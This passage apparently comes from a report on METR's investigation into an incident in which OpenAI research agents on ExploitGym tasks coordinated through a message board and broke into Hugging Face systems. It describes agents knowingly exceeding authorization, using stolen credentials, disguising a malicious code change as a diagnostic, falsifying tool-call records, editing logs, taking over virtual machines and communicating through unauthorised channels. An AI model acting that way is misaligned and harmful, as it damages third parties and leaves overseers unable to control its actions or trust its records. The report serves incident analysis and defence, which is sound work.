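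METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from reasoning text to 30. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The team also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

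### How much the records covered

The team started its first visit with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI then added about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check their coverage, the team randomly sampled messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

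For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that collected the transcripts of agents that had come across the main board. The team then drew 100 new messages. For 93 of them, AI analysts found the exact action that wrote the message, and they identified a likely author for six more. METR therefore estimates that the final set of transcripts covers a bit over 90 percent of activity on the board. The margin of error for a sample of 100 puts the coverage between about 86 and 97 percent.

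An action that left no message on the board couldn't enter the sample, so some gaps stay hidden, as they do when an agent's log is compared with a file store's log. The agents also communicated elsewhere, for example through files on outside services, but METR thinks those channels carried only a small part of the traffic.

Some activity is missing from the transcripts because the software reset an agent's container, the closed-off environment in which it worked. A reset wiped the recent part of the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but the agent's messages stayed on the message board. In its reasoning text, one agent mentioned messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

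At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but it doesn't know what happened, so it also doesn't know how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

The board's 1.2 million entries are also easy to misread, because about 87 percent were fragments of files that agents had split to fit the server's limits. The total therefore greatly overstates how many messages the agents posted.

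### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but not for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that it couldn't recover the action times with the time and computing power available. Without them, the team could read what each agent did but often couldn't tell which of two agents had done something first.

It solved most of the problem with clues inside the transcripts. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for example when they asked the computer for the date. If an agent saw the time t_a and then, n steps later, the time t_b, the estimated time of step k in between is:

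t_k = t_a + (k / n) × (t_b − t_a)

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 10:00 and again ten steps later at 10:20. The formula places the end of the fifth step at 10:10. If the first step was a download that took 16 minutes and the other nine split the remaining four minutes equally, the fifth step ended at about 10:18.

To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for the ten that lay between known times were accurate to within a few minutes.

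METR's report puts the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials at around 09:40 on 10 July, and OpenAI's report puts it at 09:41. But METR's report mentions two credentials, while OpenAI's mentions 14.

An error of a few minutes in the estimated times makes little difference to the overall timeline of the attack, which took days, but it could obscure which agents influenced others. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified records of their tool calls before the agent whose method became popular on the board did. The three may have worked out how to do this independently, or the estimated times may be wrong.

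### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent falsified tool calls, so the recorded command or result isn't the real one. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a command should have printed one word, but the transcript records a different word that the agent had chosen as proof that the falsification worked.

The agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task, but they had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Their attempts to fool the scorer they expected damaged the evidence for investigators, whom they were not trying to mislead.

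The true share is probably above 7 percent. The automated search missed a falsified call that the team knew about from other work, made by the agent that had started the message board. More skilful forgeries would also be harder to notice. METR argues that if agents had managed to erase all trace of their tampering, some transcripts would show intermediate attempts, and it found none. This makes large-scale falsification unlikely, but the argument depends on a search known to miss cases.

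OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use, but METR says the agents altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. These statements could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use another copy, or if OpenAI meant a different set of runs, but neither report confirms either explanation. A company that plans to rely on automated monitoring needs to know which copy the monitor reads and whether an agent can change it.

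Attempts to alter the logs did less harm. Many agents edited log files that they could reach inside their containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate mechanism had produced. This supports the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to keep logs where agents can't write to them.

The message board is less reliable evidence. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server that held it. METR saw agents try to delete or change messages but never saw them succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they altered the copy much. It had no transcripts from 19 July to confirm this.

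An operating-system log could have shown which commands really ran. But some agents had also taken control of the virtual machine around their container, so they could have altered a log kept on that machine too. A trustworthy second record would have had to come from outside the virtual machine, such as from the host computer or the network.

### When AI reads the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript, or about 70 working years for all 1,300. The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which worked through the transcripts in sections and picked out passages for people to check. The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript.

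The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data when it made a figure, and the team took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the team could not have completed the inquiry in six days without AI.

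Some errors were matters of judgement. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless diagnostic. The AI analyst that summarised this did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

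GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have recognised one. Using a different company's model for part of the work would have given the team a useful comparison.

The team used the model to search the full set 12 times, each time for one kind of behaviour. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results. Three to six of these were genuine, and none of those agents actually warned anyone. The team could check ten results by hand, but had no time to read much of the output of several other searches, including those on teamwork and on evading security checks, so some evidence in the transcripts may have gone unused.

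### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

To learn why agents joined, AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 that did so during the peak hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. They labelled every reason they found in the reasoning text, so one agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
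| To get shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysts also assigned each agent a main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier transcripts for about 30. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

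METR's explanation fits better with what the agents already knew. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so there was no proper solution to steal. They could already calculate the flags but lacked a way past the check they imagined. However, the 60 to 30 split is weak evidence, because the team had no time to inspect the labels carefully and an earlier agent's transcript might contain both a solution and clues about the scorer.

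The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. Better protection for answers would help against agents trying to steal them, but would do little about agents that wrongly think someone is checking their methods. Removing impossible tasks or explaining the scoring might work better for those agents.

OpenAI has other evidence that impossible tasks played a part. Of the 898 tasks in its tests, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. These figures don't depend on how anyone interprets the reasoning text. But they can't fully separate the effect of a task's difficulty from that of the run's length, because agents also joined the board more often the longer they worked.

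Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, but it seems fairly strong evidence here because the agents were making long plans that needed written working, and a search for agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning text found none. The text also shows that the agents knew they were exceeding their authorization. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

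Hugging Face's own investigators reached a compatible view. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do, and was somewhat cautious about it. METR writes that the agent could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials.

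### A model that nobody could rerun

Investigators could take the agent that mentioned its peers and rerun its decision many times, with and without the messages about other agents.

METR couldn't do this because it had no access to the research model. OpenAI told the team that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents. Results from it might not apply to the research model, which OpenAI had trained specifically for persistence and teamwork.

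Restricting access to the model was a reasonable precaution, since agents running on it had just broken into two companies' systems, but it removed the best way to test an explanation. OpenAI says it moved the model to restricted storage, so that test may still be possible in a sealed environment with substitutes for its tools.

In a related test, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model gets the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. This suggests that the bare test set-up contributed to the incident. But OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it stopped running the research model on 25 July. The comparison also changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered.

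OpenAI also looked for an explanation in the model's training, and found cases in which agents had been rewarded for communicating through improvised channels. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication became much more common over time. These findings make the message board less surprising, but they come from OpenAI alone, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

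### What developers should keep

A year before the incident, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a way to investigate such cases. It divides causes into system-related factors such as training, contextual factors such as prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as misunderstanding a request. All three appear in this case. Training had rewarded improvised communication, the agents had impossible tasks and messages urging them on, and they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

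Under the proposal, companies that develop or deploy agents would keep three kinds of information for telling such causes apart, and would give it to investigators on request.

| Information | What METR and Redwood had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning text, and the message board | Times of single actions, activity lost in resets, and certainty that every tool call was genuine |
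| System documentation and access | Conversations with researchers, and use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Use of the main model |
| Information about tools | A copy of the messages on the package server | Direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure |

METR relied on the two companies' accounts for the technical details of what the agents did inside Hugging Face. An investigator with the right to request information from only one company would have lacked the other's account.

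Recording a time for each action would have taken little effort and saved the team from having to reconstruct the order of events. The lack of timestamps is surprising in a system whose transcripts include every word of an agent's reasoning. Keeping a copy of the tool calls where the agents could not reach it would have taken more work, but it would have removed most of the doubt about the altered transcripts.

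Retaining records also does little good if investigators see only some of them. OpenAI still had most of the relevant transcripts in early August, but METR's team was working with a set that covered less than a third of the attack. The team asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI replied that assembling everything would take substantial time. The team received a nearly complete set on its third visit, 12 days later, and only then learned that some of the tool calls were false.
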